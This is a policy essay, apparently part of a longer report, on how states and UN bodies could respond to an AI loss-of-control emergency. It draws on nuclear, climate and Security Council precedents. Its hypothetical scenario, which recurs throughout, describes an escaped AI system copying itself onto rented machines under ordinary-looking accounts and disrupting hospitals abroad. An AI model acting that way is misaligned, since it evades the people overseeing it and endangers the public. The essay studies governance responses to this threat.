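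State D may have no such evidence. Its officials would see hospital computers failing, which criminals, hostile states and bad software updates can also cause. Copies of an AI system can run on rented machines under ordinary-looking accounts, and cloud companies abroad would hold most of the records. Even Hugging Face, with the intruders in its own systems, could not tell whose they were. A duty to notify therefore matters more for AI than for reactors, but it is also easier to break because fewer outsiders can detect the breach.

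An AI incident is also usually harder than a reactor accident to tell apart from an attack. Nobody in Stockholm thought the Soviet Union had blown up its own power plant on purpose. Researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warn that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation, and a prompt alert could prevent that. But a state that had launched an attack could send the same alert and blame an escaped system. Bessent has alleged that Chinese AI models have been used in cyberattacks, so American officials might not believe a Chinese message reporting an accident.

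The sender could make an alert more credible by doing things an attacker would avoid, such as handing over the addresses of the copies, shutting down the developer's own machines and letting foreign experts inspect the logs. None of this would be conclusive, since an attacker might give up some copies to protect the rest.

### When two states warn only each other

Suppose State A has a channel of this kind with a rival AI power and uses it at hour 1. The rival can protect its networks and will probably not mistake the event for an attack. State D, which will suffer the worst harm, learns nothing. If this were a nuclear accident, the nuclear convention would require State A to tell every state that might be affected, but a bilateral channel imposes no such duty.

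The two powers might also start to use the channel to make decisions. By hour 3 they could have agreed on the cut-off that disables State D's hospitals, each satisfied because the only other government it fears has consented. They may speak for themselves, but even together they would have no mandate from anyone else. France raised a similar objection in 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to consult each other urgently if nuclear war threatened. Its foreign minister, Michel Jobert, feared that they would settle Europe's affairs without the Europeans.

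Supporters of a narrow channel reply that two governments can agree on procedures in months, while 193 might take years and the next incident might happen before they finish. They also argue that the United States and China build most of the leading systems, and that a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers could do more damage than the AI system itself. Secrecy is also easier with two parties. An analyst in China Daily argues for cooperation limited to shared dangers, citing how Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks together while competing fiercely.

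They can also point out that narrow arrangements have grown. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before testing long-range missiles. In 2002 more than ninety states adopted a code of conduct that includes a similar practice, and over 140 have now joined. But this took fourteen years, and China has never joined. The 1986 conventions also weaken the argument from speed, because they were global and states negotiated them in one summer. Admittedly, every government had just seen at Chernobyl how much harm silence could do, and the experts could build on existing voluntary IAEA guidelines.

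So there is a good case for starting with two states, but not for stopping there. It is doubtful that the channel will widen. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Neither country was among the first signatories of the Paris Call in November, so the two governments most likely to be in State A's position have promised to warn each other but have made no such promise to the states that signed.

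The agreement could include one extra sentence requiring whoever sends an alert to also warn every other state that may be harmed, with fewer technical details if necessary. Even a government that wants no global regulator could accept this, because both governments would remain free to decide what to do about their own systems. State D would hear at hour 2 that its cloud services might fail, and its hospitals could start their generators before the cut-off.

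## Consent and inclusion: climate negotiations

A warning at hour 2 would help State D prepare, but State D would still have no say in whether the cut-off went ahead. In climate negotiations, almost every state has a say. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which opened for signature in 1992, has 198 parties, which meet every year as the Conference of the Parties. They include the largest emitters and the island states that may disappear, although in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw.

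### The voting rule that nobody adopted

The conference had to adopt rules of procedure at its first session, in Berlin in 1995. Draft rule 42 would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort if consensus failed, as is normal at the UN. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters resisted it. Lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests advised them, openly passing notes to delegates during meetings. The United States and some European donors also wanted financial decisions to require consensus, because poorer countries could have outvoted them. The convention required consensus to adopt the rules themselves, so opponents of voting could block the draft rule by continuing to object.

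The conference still applies the rules as a draft, without rule 42. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) prints the rival versions of that rule in square brackets, which mark text that the parties have not agreed on. Delegates once held what amounted to a secret ballot to decide where to put the secretariat, but the chair insisted it was an "informal confidential survey".

The parties have never defined consensus. In practice it usually means that nobody states an objection. The chair says there are none, bangs a gavel and declares the decision adopted, so a great deal depends on what the chair notices. In Doha in 2012, the president of the conference ignored Russia's unmistakable request to speak. Russia then held up one of the convention's permanent bodies for a whole session in 2013, as Depledge recounts. A small state that was ignored would struggle to cause as much disruption.

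A delegation of three people cannot follow a dozen meetings at once, so states negotiate in groups. The Group of 77 and China includes more than 130 developing countries, and smaller groups represent Africa, the least developed countries and small island states. One member speaks for each group, although the others can still disagree in public. Small island states have their own seat on the Bureau, the committee that helps run the conference. Observers such as charities and UN agencies may speak if the president invites them and fewer than a third of the parties present object, but they take no part in decisions.

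### Copenhagen, Cancún and Baku

Three conferences show how far a chair can stretch consensus.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 | Baku, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the final text | Leaders of 25 to 30 countries | The Mexican presidency, from the parties' working drafts | The Azerbaijani presidency, after closed consultations |
| Who objected | About six countries | Bolivia | India, with support from several others |
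| When the conference heard them | Before the decision | Before the decision | After the decision |
| What the chair concluded | No consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Result | The conference "took note" of the text | Adopted | Adopted |

**Copenhagen.** The Copenhagen Accord came from a late meeting of leaders on 18 December 2009, and US President Barack Obama announced it to the press before the full conference had seen it. In *Copenhagen climate summit ends in discord*, a critical account, Khor counts 26 countries at that meeting. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, opened the closing session at three in the morning and gave delegates an hour to read the text, consult and decide. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), Bolivia was offended at being given sixty minutes to decide on the lives of millions. Tuvalu, a Pacific state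 of about ten thousand people, complained that others had offered it money and replied that "our future is not for sale".

But most governments wanted to adopt the text. Grenada, speaking for the small islands, pointed out that its prime minister had helped to negotiate it and called the process "sincere and legitimate". Tuvalu belonged to the same group, but Grenada's support did not amount to Tuvalu's consent.

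Rasmussen found no consensus, and later that morning the conference only took note of the accord. Governments that agreed with it could add their names. According to the UNFCCC, the secretariat would list no country without its written confirmation, and more than 140 eventually joined. This was a fairly good solution, since the supporters could go ahead without claiming to speak for the others.

A year later in Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, told delegates daily that there was no secret Mexican text and that every country could attend every meeting. Ministers led the talks in pairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and reported back in open sessions. But on the last evening, Espinosa circulated a text under her own responsibility. Delegates had about three and a half hours with it before they discussed it, not much more than in Copenhagen. This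 time they gave her a standing ovation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010).

Bolivia said that it had not given the conference president a mandate to write such a text. When she proposed adopting it, Bolivia's delegate objected, and she promised that the record would show his position. He objected again, and she declared the decision adopted, as the UNFCCC's report of the session confirms. She explained that "consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto".

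In November 2024 the conference in Baku was setting a new target for climate finance. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year. The final text set a target of $300 billion a year by 2035, with a vaguer call to raise the larger sum from all sources. The conference president, Mukhtar Babayev, declared it adopted more than a day after the talks were due to end. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then objected that India had asked to speak before the decision and that the adoption had been stage-managed. Nigeria, Bolivia and Cuba also protested, but the decision stood.

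### Why Cancún was easier to accept

One reason for the difference is that only Bolivia objected in Cancún, whereas about six countries had opposed the Copenhagen text. Delegates could also trace most of the Cancún text to working groups that had spent years on it. The leaders at Copenhagen had produced theirs in a closed meeting, and some delegates first read about it on the internet.

But the Cancún delegates also feared another failure, which many thought would push governments to abandon the UN process. Third World Network, which is critical of the outcome, reports that many developing countries accepted drafts they disliked because the choice seemed to be "all or nothing". The delegates' applause is good evidence that they saw the outcome as legitimate, but weak evidence that Espinosa had the right to overrule Bolivia. Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, concludes that Cancún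 stretched the concept of consensus further than the climate talks had before, and that the conference decides in a legal vacuum.

Cancún did clearly better than Copenhagen on two of the six tests of legitimacy set out earlier, giving reasons and including those who would bear the consequences. It did no better on prior mandate, since no rule let the chair override an objector in either year. In Baku, India got to speak only when it could no longer affect the result. Babayev's defenders can say that the talks were close to collapse and that a worse deal, or none, was likely the following year. That may justify ending the debate, but hearing India first would have taken only a few minutes, which an emergency body could almost always spare too.

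### Influence without power

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), founded in 1990, now has 39 members. Together they have under one per cent of the world's people and produce a similarly small share of its emissions, so they cannot pressure other states with threats. But they make up about a fifth of the states in the negotiations, and they submitted drafts early. Before the Berlin conference, they had proposed a treaty under which rich countries would cut carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for those countries, though the cuts averaged only about five per cent and covered a later period.

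The island states' greatest success was the temperature limit of 1.5°C. Most governments preferred 2°C, and the Copenhagen text and the Cancún decision mentioned the lower figure only as something to consider in a later review. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to pursue efforts to stay within 1.5°C. By then the islands had scientific advice on what the extra half degree would do to them, and allies in Europe and among other poor countries.

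The island states have had less success in securing money and in getting emissions cut. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on their behalf, an insurance scheme through which rich countries would pay for damage from rising seas. Governments set up a work programme on loss and damage in Cancún but did not agree to create a fund until 2022, and three years later pledges to it had not reached a billion dollars. In Paris the islands also had to accept a sentence under which the treaty's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. In Baku they sought at least $39 billion a year for themselves and walked out of a meeting because they felt nobody was listening, but they did not get the money. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the world's average temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

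State D could copy some of these methods, but the record suggests that inclusion changes powerful states' promises more easily than their actions.

### Taking the question to a court

Vanuatu eventually looked for help outside the climate conference. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific began campaigning for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on what states owe one another over climate change. Vanuatu's government took up the idea and gathered more than a hundred co-sponsors. The General Assembly made the request in March 2023 without a vote. If a few oil exporters had objected, the Assembly could have held a vote, an option the climate conference did not have.

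Ninety-six states and eleven international organisations took part in the hearings. On 23 July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating companies. They rejected several large emitters' argument that only the climate treaties apply. A state that breaches its duties may have to end the breach, and may owe compensation if the victim can show a sufficient causal link between the breach and the harm.

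The opinion gives affected states an authoritative account of the law, which they can cite in negotiations and in national courts. It is not binding, however, and Vanuatu cannot use it to close a coal mine in another country. The opinion may also matter for AI, because due diligence can require a government to supervise a company before anything goes wrong, whereas the Corfu Channel judgment was about a danger that the territorial state already knew of. If judges applied similar reasoning to AI, State A would find it harder to defend itself by saying that it never asked what the developer was doing. Judges have not yet done so, and the climate judges relied on decades of agreed science, which AI lacks.

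The process took six years, from the students' campaign to the opinion. A court could set out the duties beforehand or tell State D afterwards what it was owed, but it could not take part in the decision at hour 6.

### Who is missing from AI agreements

In September 2024 a UN advisory body of 39 experts examined seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members, were party to none, and most of these were in the developing world.

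The first of these figures is less striking than it looks, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. The second is harder to discount, although signing a declaration gives a country little influence. Some governments also lack the specialists to take part. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh name differences in countries' development, capacity and priorities as obstacles to cooperation, and including more countries in negotiations would not remove them.

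The count is now out of date because more governments have since joined international AI initiatives. In February 2026, nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi, and every UN member can take part in the UN's new dialogue on AI. The arrangements most relevant to a loss-of-control event include far fewer governments. The channel between Washington and Beijing is limited to those two, and most governments had not signed the Paris Call by late November. More countries can discuss AI than in 2024, but most would still have no part in handling an emergency.

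The small islands could at least cite science that their opponents had helped to approve. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international network that could give State D evidence of its own. Independent of the developers and of any single country, it would watch for escaped AI systems using public traces, such as chat logs that users share and records of where computers are hosted. They accept that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, so the network would help State D more in negotiating rules beforehand than in checking State A's claims at hour 6.

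### Years of talks, or a few hours

The climate conference was not designed for emergencies. Under its draft rules, a state that wants a special session has up to six months to get the support of a third of the parties, and the secretariat must then give two months' notice. Even the resented one-hour deadline at Copenhagen came after two years of formal negotiation. If State A sent a shutdown plan to 193 governments at hour 6 and gave them an hour to respond, most would have no prepared position, and many would have nobody awake with the authority to adopt one.

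States therefore have to be included mainly before an emergency. They would negotiate the rules in advance, when State D can still bring lawyers and allies, and leave only a few questions for the emergency itself, such as whether a government consents to disconnecting certain machines for a day, or which services a cut-off must spare. Each government would name a delegate and a deputy with written authority to answer these questions. The climate convention already has a national contact in each government, but uses them for sending documents months in advance.

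Staffing a desk day and night takes at least five people, which is a lot for a country of ten thousand. Small states could share a desk, as they share spokespeople in climate talks. Tuvalu's dissent in Copenhagen shows that the officer on duty should pass on each government's answer separately, unless those governments have agreed in writing on a common answer.

The rules would also have to define what silence means. In Dubai in 2023, the president of the climate conference gavelled through the main decision while delegates from the Alliance of Small Island States were still outside, agreeing on their position. Samoa's delegate, speaking for the alliance, told the conference afterwards that they had not been in the room. Many others rose to applaud her, but the decision stood. Treating absence as consent would be much worse in an AI event, where a missing delegate may have lost power or telephone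 service because of the system itself. The rules could treat silence after a short deadline as permission only for steps that are easily reversed.

Consensus would be a poor rule for the night of the event, because State C could stop everything by objecting. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) examines a softer reading of consensus, in which a state that disagrees steps aside and lets the others proceed. That would work for a joint warning or a common list of addresses to block, because the other states could act without State C. It would not work for switching off machines inside State C, because State C would have to allow the shutdown it objects to.

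### Whether states would bind themselves in advance

Sceptics can point to rule 42. Governments have failed for more than thirty years to agree on how to vote, because those who expected to lose votes preferred to keep a veto. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to introduce voting, but the proposal never gained enough support, and the conference has not discussed it since 2018. A state with leading AI developers has similar reasons to refuse a rule that lets others delay its response. It can guess that it will more often be State A than State D, and so would gain little from the rule.

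This objection is strong against any plan to let a majority give orders, but weaker against narrower promises. The governments that could not agree on rule 42 had already accepted, in the convention, that a three-quarters majority can adopt amendments. They accepted this because an amendment generally binds only the states that ratify it. The nuclear conventions of 1986 similarly created duties to warn without letting other states decide for the country where the accident happened. States seem more willing to accept procedures in advance when they keep the final decision about their own territory.

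State A might also benefit. If it had promised beforehand to call State D and hear its objection, and State D had promised to answer within half an hour, State A could act after that time with much less risk that State D would treat the cut-off as an attack. Even so, the most powerful states may well decline to take part, as the United States is doing with the climate convention. Without waiting for them, the other governments could appoint the delegates, share the night desk and publish the list of services that must stay on. State A's officials would then at least know whom to call.

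## What the United Nations can do on behalf of all states

The governments that would have to appoint those delegates have already given a small group of states the power to decide for them. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, all 193 members give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and agree that it "acts on their behalf" in carrying out that responsibility. Of the Council's fifteen members, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

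States have given the UN Security Council a mandate to act on peace and security. A crisis board that states set up six hours into an emergency would have no comparable mandate. But the Council's mandate does not cover every emergency, because it is limited to peace and security, and it does not make the Council a representative of humanity, because it comes from states.

### The path to a binding order

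Suppose that at hour 10 State C still denies that anything is wrong, and the Council wants the data centre there off the network. The Charter sets out four steps:

1. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. It chooses its measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, and Article 42 covers force.
3. It votes under Article 27. At least nine members must vote in favour, and no permanent member may vote against.
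4. Under Article 25, all UN members must carry out the decision.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the term broadly. In 1992 it found that the human tragedy caused by Somalia's civil war was such a threat. Judges of the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia held in 1995 that the Council's discretion is wide but not unlimited. An AI system that nobody can stop and that may soon harm forty countries would probably qualify. Persuading nine governments at hour 10 that the forecast is right would be harder.

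Although Article 41 dates from 1945, it fits this danger well because it allows the Council to interrupt "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The Council could order State C to disconnect the machines, and order every other state to cut its network links to the data centre. The second order could work even if State C ignored the first, but it would also cut off the data centre's other users.

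Under Article 42 the Council could go further and authorise force. The Charter provides for members to sign agreements putting troops at the Council's disposal, but no member ever has, so the Council relies on states willing to act. An air strike on the data centre would kill people and leave the copies in State B running, which makes it very hard to justify at hour 10.

Under Article 40, the Council can take the milder step of calling for provisional measures that leave everyone's legal position unchanged. In State B, it could tell both groups to isolate the machines without deciding which group is the government.

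Whether a Security Council resolution binds states depends largely on its wording, and the ICJ said in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that the terms of each resolution must be examined. A paragraph normally binds if the Council "decides" something in it, but not if the Council only "urges" it. A binding order also overrides duties under other treaties, so State C could not cite a trade agreement as a reason not to comply. States can still disobey a binding order. The ICJ said in the same opinion that South Africa had to leave Namibia, as the Council had demanded, but South Africa stayed until 1990.

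The Stimson Center, an American research institute, complains that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams, but the Security Council can act quickly. The Charter requires each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so that the Council can meet at any hour. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council demanded a withdrawal little more than a day later. This was possible only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings in protest that the government in Taipei held China's seat.

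### If State A or State C has a veto

A permanent member may vote on an order against itself. The Charter requires the parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it imposes measures. The outcome in the four-state example therefore depends on which state, if any, has a permanent seat.

| Permanent member | What the Council could still do | What that member could block |
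|---|---|---|
| None of the four | Order State C to disconnect the machines, and other states to cut their links | Nothing, though State C might have an ally with a veto |
| State A | The same | Any order to hand over the developer's logs, admit inspectors or spare State D's hospitals |
| State C | Meet and hear evidence | Any finding of a threat, and any order |

State C could not prevent a meeting because decisions on the agenda are procedural and need only nine votes. On 31 January 2022 the Council voted by ten to two to discuss Russian troops near Ukraine, despite Russia's objection. On 25 February, the day after the invasion, eleven members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw, but Russia vetoed it. Even if State C vetoed a resolution, a meeting about its data centre might help, since the evidence would reach operators in State C who had heard only their government's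 denial.

The case in which State A is a permanent member of the Security Council is less dramatic but perhaps more troubling. State A could veto any order directed at it, so the Council could give orders to every state except the one where the problem began. This is also the most likely case, since the United States and China build most of the leading systems.

A permanent member might choose not to use its veto. State A might welcome an order against the data centres abroad and accept some duties of its own in return, and an uncontrolled system that threatened all five permanent members would give them a common interest. Governments could also ask permanent members to promise in advance not to vote against credible Council action when one of their own developers has lost control of a system. Since 2015 more than 120 states, including Britain and France, have signed a code with a similar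 promise about action to end mass atrocities. But China, Russia and the United States have not signed it, and there is little reason to expect them to accept the new promise more readily.

### How the Council has treated disease and dangerous weapons

The Council has several times dealt with dangers that did not come from an army, and the results differ a great deal.

The most forceful example is resolution 1540 of April 2004. Investigators had recently exposed a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya and others. About seven months after US President George W. Bush proposed such a resolution, the Council unanimously ordered every state to make it illegal for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to build them. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted in favour,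 though it had argued beforehand that a Council whose five permanent members held both nuclear weapons and vetoes was not the best body to oversee such matters.

A similar resolution on AI could require every state to name a contact who can be reached at any time, and to pass a law allowing its officials to disconnect a data centre at short notice. State C would then have had these duties before the event. Pakistan's objection would apply to this resolution too, with AI developers in place of nuclear weapons. The five permanent members would also have to agree on it, and the Council has no easy way to punish a state that passes the law but never uses it.

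Resolution 2177 of September 2014 declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, the first time the Security Council had said this of a disease. More than 130 states co-sponsored it. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked the UN for help, and the Council called on other states to send medical staff and lift travel restrictions, but did not order them to do either. Similar attention from the Council could bring State D engineers and generators, but it would do much less about State C, which has not asked for help and does not want attention.

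The same method failed badly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire on 23 March 2020 so that health workers could reach people in war zones. The Council took a hundred days to support him, mainly because China wanted the text to mention WHO and the United States did not. Resolution 2532 of 1 July 2020, which does not mention WHO, demanded an end to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a pause of at least ninety days. It says only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, which is weaker than the finding that Article 39 requires.

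The Council can also leave a danger to other bodies. In December 2021, twelve members supported a resolution on climate change and security. Russia vetoed it, arguing that the subject belonged in the climate talks, and India also voted against it.

These cases suggest that the Council acts fastest when the affected governments ask for help or when the burden falls mostly on states without a veto. In 2020, a dispute between two permanent members over a single name delayed the Council by more than three months. In an emergency, the two governments that now disagree about whether to write "AI" or "super intelligence" would have only hours to agree on a text.

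### The General Assembly

In August 1950 the Soviet Union ended the boycott that had let the Security Council act on Korea, and it began vetoing resolutions. In November the General Assembly adopted resolution 377, known as "Uniting for Peace". Under it, if a veto prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly may take up the matter. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call the Assembly into emergency session within 24 hours, and permanent members cannot veto that call.

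In 1956 Britain and France, which were invading Egypt, vetoed Security Council action on the Suez crisis. The General Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, which entered Egypt with Egypt's consent. After Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly met within three days. On 2 March it voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, and Russia ignored the demand.

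The Assembly can recommend collective measures but cannot order them. On the 2022 timetable, it would vote about three days after the system began harming forty countries. A recommendation could still help governments that wanted to cut their links to State C's data centre, because they could show their own citizens and State C that most of the world agreed. State D would have a vote in the Assembly, which it would lack in the Council unless it were an elected member.

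Under a rule adopted in April 2022, the Assembly also meets within ten working days of any veto to debate it. This makes the permanent member that cast the veto explain itself in public, but far too late to affect the response on the first day.

### The Secretary-General and the Emergency Platform

Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace to the Security Council's attention, but it does not guarantee that the Council will act. Dag Hammarskjöld used this power in July 1960, when newly independent Congo asked for military help. The Council met that evening and authorised a UN force before dawn, and the first troops arrived the next day. António Guterres invoked the article over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution.

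Any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to the Council, so State D would not have to wait for the Secretary-General. Article 99 matters most when affected governments do not yet understand what is happening, or fear the state they would have to name. At hour 3, a developer's employee could tell the Secretary-General's staff what State A was concealing. The Secretary-General could then raise it without State D having to accuse State A.

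In 2021 Guterres proposed a broader tool, an Emergency Platform for crises that hit many countries and sectors at once, and in 2023 he asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene one automatically. The platform would have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited time. His list of possible triggers included destructive activity in cyberspace and disruptions to global digital connectivity, which closely match the situation at hour 48.

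Several governments were uneasy about letting the UN Secretary-General decide when a global crisis had begun. The Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in September 2024, affirms his role in convening them and asks him to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to such crises "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. It does not give him the power to launch an emergency response automatically.

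The platform would have had no power to command anyone, so the loss is smaller than it may appear. A Secretary-General can still invite governments and developers to a call without a special mandate. But when the call has been agreed in advance, the list of participants is known, the telephone numbers have been tested, and officials do not have to spend the first hour asking why they are on the line. Defenders of the weaker text could reply that a small state has reason to fear a vague emergency power, even one that only convenes meetings, because stronger participants would probably dominate those meetings.

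### An empty office in January 2027

Guterres leaves on 31 December 2026 after ten years, and nobody yet knows who will hold these powers after him. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto to win the Security Council's recommendation, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026).

By 4 December the Council had held ten secret straw polls without finding such a person, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). In the latest poll, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade agency, had eleven votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Only one permanent member opposed Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, but she had eight votes in favour, one fewer than she needed. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might have to make "contingency plans", and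 some diplomats spoke of an under-secretary-general serving as caretaker.

Massoud (2026), in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, points out that the Charter has no provision for what happens if the Security Council cannot agree on a Secretary-General. There is one awkward precedent. In 1950 the Soviet Union blocked a second term for Trygve Lie, and the General Assembly extended his term by three years. The Soviet Union then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952.

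A caretaker could run the UN's offices, but it is unclear whether a caretaker could bring a matter to the Security Council under Article 99, which names only the Secretary-General. A permanent member that disliked the caretaker's message could easily question the caretaker's authority to send it. The General Assembly could reduce this risk before the end of December by stating that whoever is in charge of the Secretary-General's office has all its powers, although a permanent member might still object.

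### What the Council heard on 23 September 2026

France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026, called a meeting on AI during the annual gathering of world leaders. The Council had discussed AI in earlier years, but *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes this meeting as the Council's first specifically on safety risks from more capable systems, including loss of control.

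France also had to justify bringing the subject to the Security Council, and argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reports that a European diplomat told Reuters the issue fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" and asked whether interacting algorithms might one day start a war. Both arguments are legally safe because they link AI to weapons or war. Neither quite covers the four-state example, in which hospitals fail without any military action, so the Ebola resolution is a better precedent for that case.

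Four guests spoke, and they asked for different things:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for the licensing of the most advanced systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He told the members that none of them could contain the threat alone, and that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race.
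- **Sam Altman** of OpenAI asked for standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and the reporting of incidents, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. He said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.
- **Dario Amodei**, the chief executive of Anthropic, had the most specific list. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents.
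- **Clement Delangue** of Hugging Face drew lessons from the July attack. He thought the greater danger lay in an unequal distribution of powerful AI.

The incident reporting Amodei requested would help State D most on the first day. Licensing, which would require someone to approve a system before its release, might prevent the event, but it would need the most agreement.

The United States rejected global regulation of AI. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," said Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He added that Americans' representatives would make rules for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. This position is coherent for ordinary lawmaking and consistent with the principle that lawmakers need a mandate.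 But it doesn't cover patients in State D, whose representatives had no say in the rules that State A made for its developer.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. His call leaves open who would be in charge of an emergency response. He also attacked major powers that seek "digital hegemony" by monopolising technology. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* took this as a reference to the United States.

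Russia agreed more with the United States than with China on that point. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua.

Britain and France wanted more. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said companies could not be left to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. But the G20 is a group of large economies, so most states in State D's position would not be members. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. Liberia, an elected member, asked the Council to keep its attention on the subject, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi.

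RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting ended without an agreement, and briefings of this kind seldom produce one. A permanent Security Council mandate over AI looks very unlikely because Russia and the United States both insist on national control. A Council order in a single emergency is less clearly ruled out, since Kratsios objected to "new global governance structures" and the Council has existed for 81 years.

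The Council returned to AI on 24 November, when it discussed AI and drones in war. Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### A panel that informs and a dialogue that discusses

The UN has two newer bodies for AI, both of which the General Assembly created in August 2025 and confined to non-military matters.

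The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and no more than two may come from any one country. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the first forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

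The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. It can also write shorter briefs, such as the one that defined loss of control. It has no power to inspect a developer or demand logs. Its brief on the July attack appeared about two months later, which is quick for a committee of forty scientists, but in an emergency the Council would need experts who had already seen the system. The panel's resolution gives it no way to fill that role.

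The Security Council's members could still help by agreeing beforehand what would count as good evidence that a developer has lost control. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the Council with intelligence on Iraqi weapons that proved largely wrong. Other members could doubt him partly because UN inspectors were in Iraq and had reported something different. If the Council heard only from State A's agency at hour 10, it would have no other account to compare with the agency's.

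The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member, as well as to companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly planned its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its co-chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion. Governments want to discuss AI. In the Assembly's annual debate in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five four years earlier. Because the Dialogue meets only once a year, it could prepare rules for an emergency but could not apply them during one.

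### Whether the Council may claim to decide for everyone

The argument for the Security Council is that it has by far the strongest prior mandate, since it is the only body whose orders almost every government has agreed in writing to carry out. WHO advises, the General Assembly recommends, and the US–China channel concerns two countries. An operator in State C who received a Council order could check that it was genuine and that State C had a legal duty to carry it out, whatever the operator thought of the fifteen governments on the Council.

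Defenders of the veto add that it keeps powerful states inside the system. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Japan, Germany and Italy left it. Without the veto, the Security Council could outvote a nuclear power and issue orders that nobody could safely enforce.

Critics reply that the permission is old and that those who gave it cannot take it back. Only four African states were among the founding members in 1945, because colonial powers ruled most of the continent. Later members had to accept Article 24 along with the rest of the Charter. Neither Africa, with 1.5 billion people, nor Latin America has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and more than fifty UN members have never sat on it. Ghana's president, John Mahama, calls reform imperative for the UN's legitimacy and survival, according to The Korea Times' *What will the next leader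 of the UN need* (2026). All five permanent members would have to ratify any change to the permanent seats.

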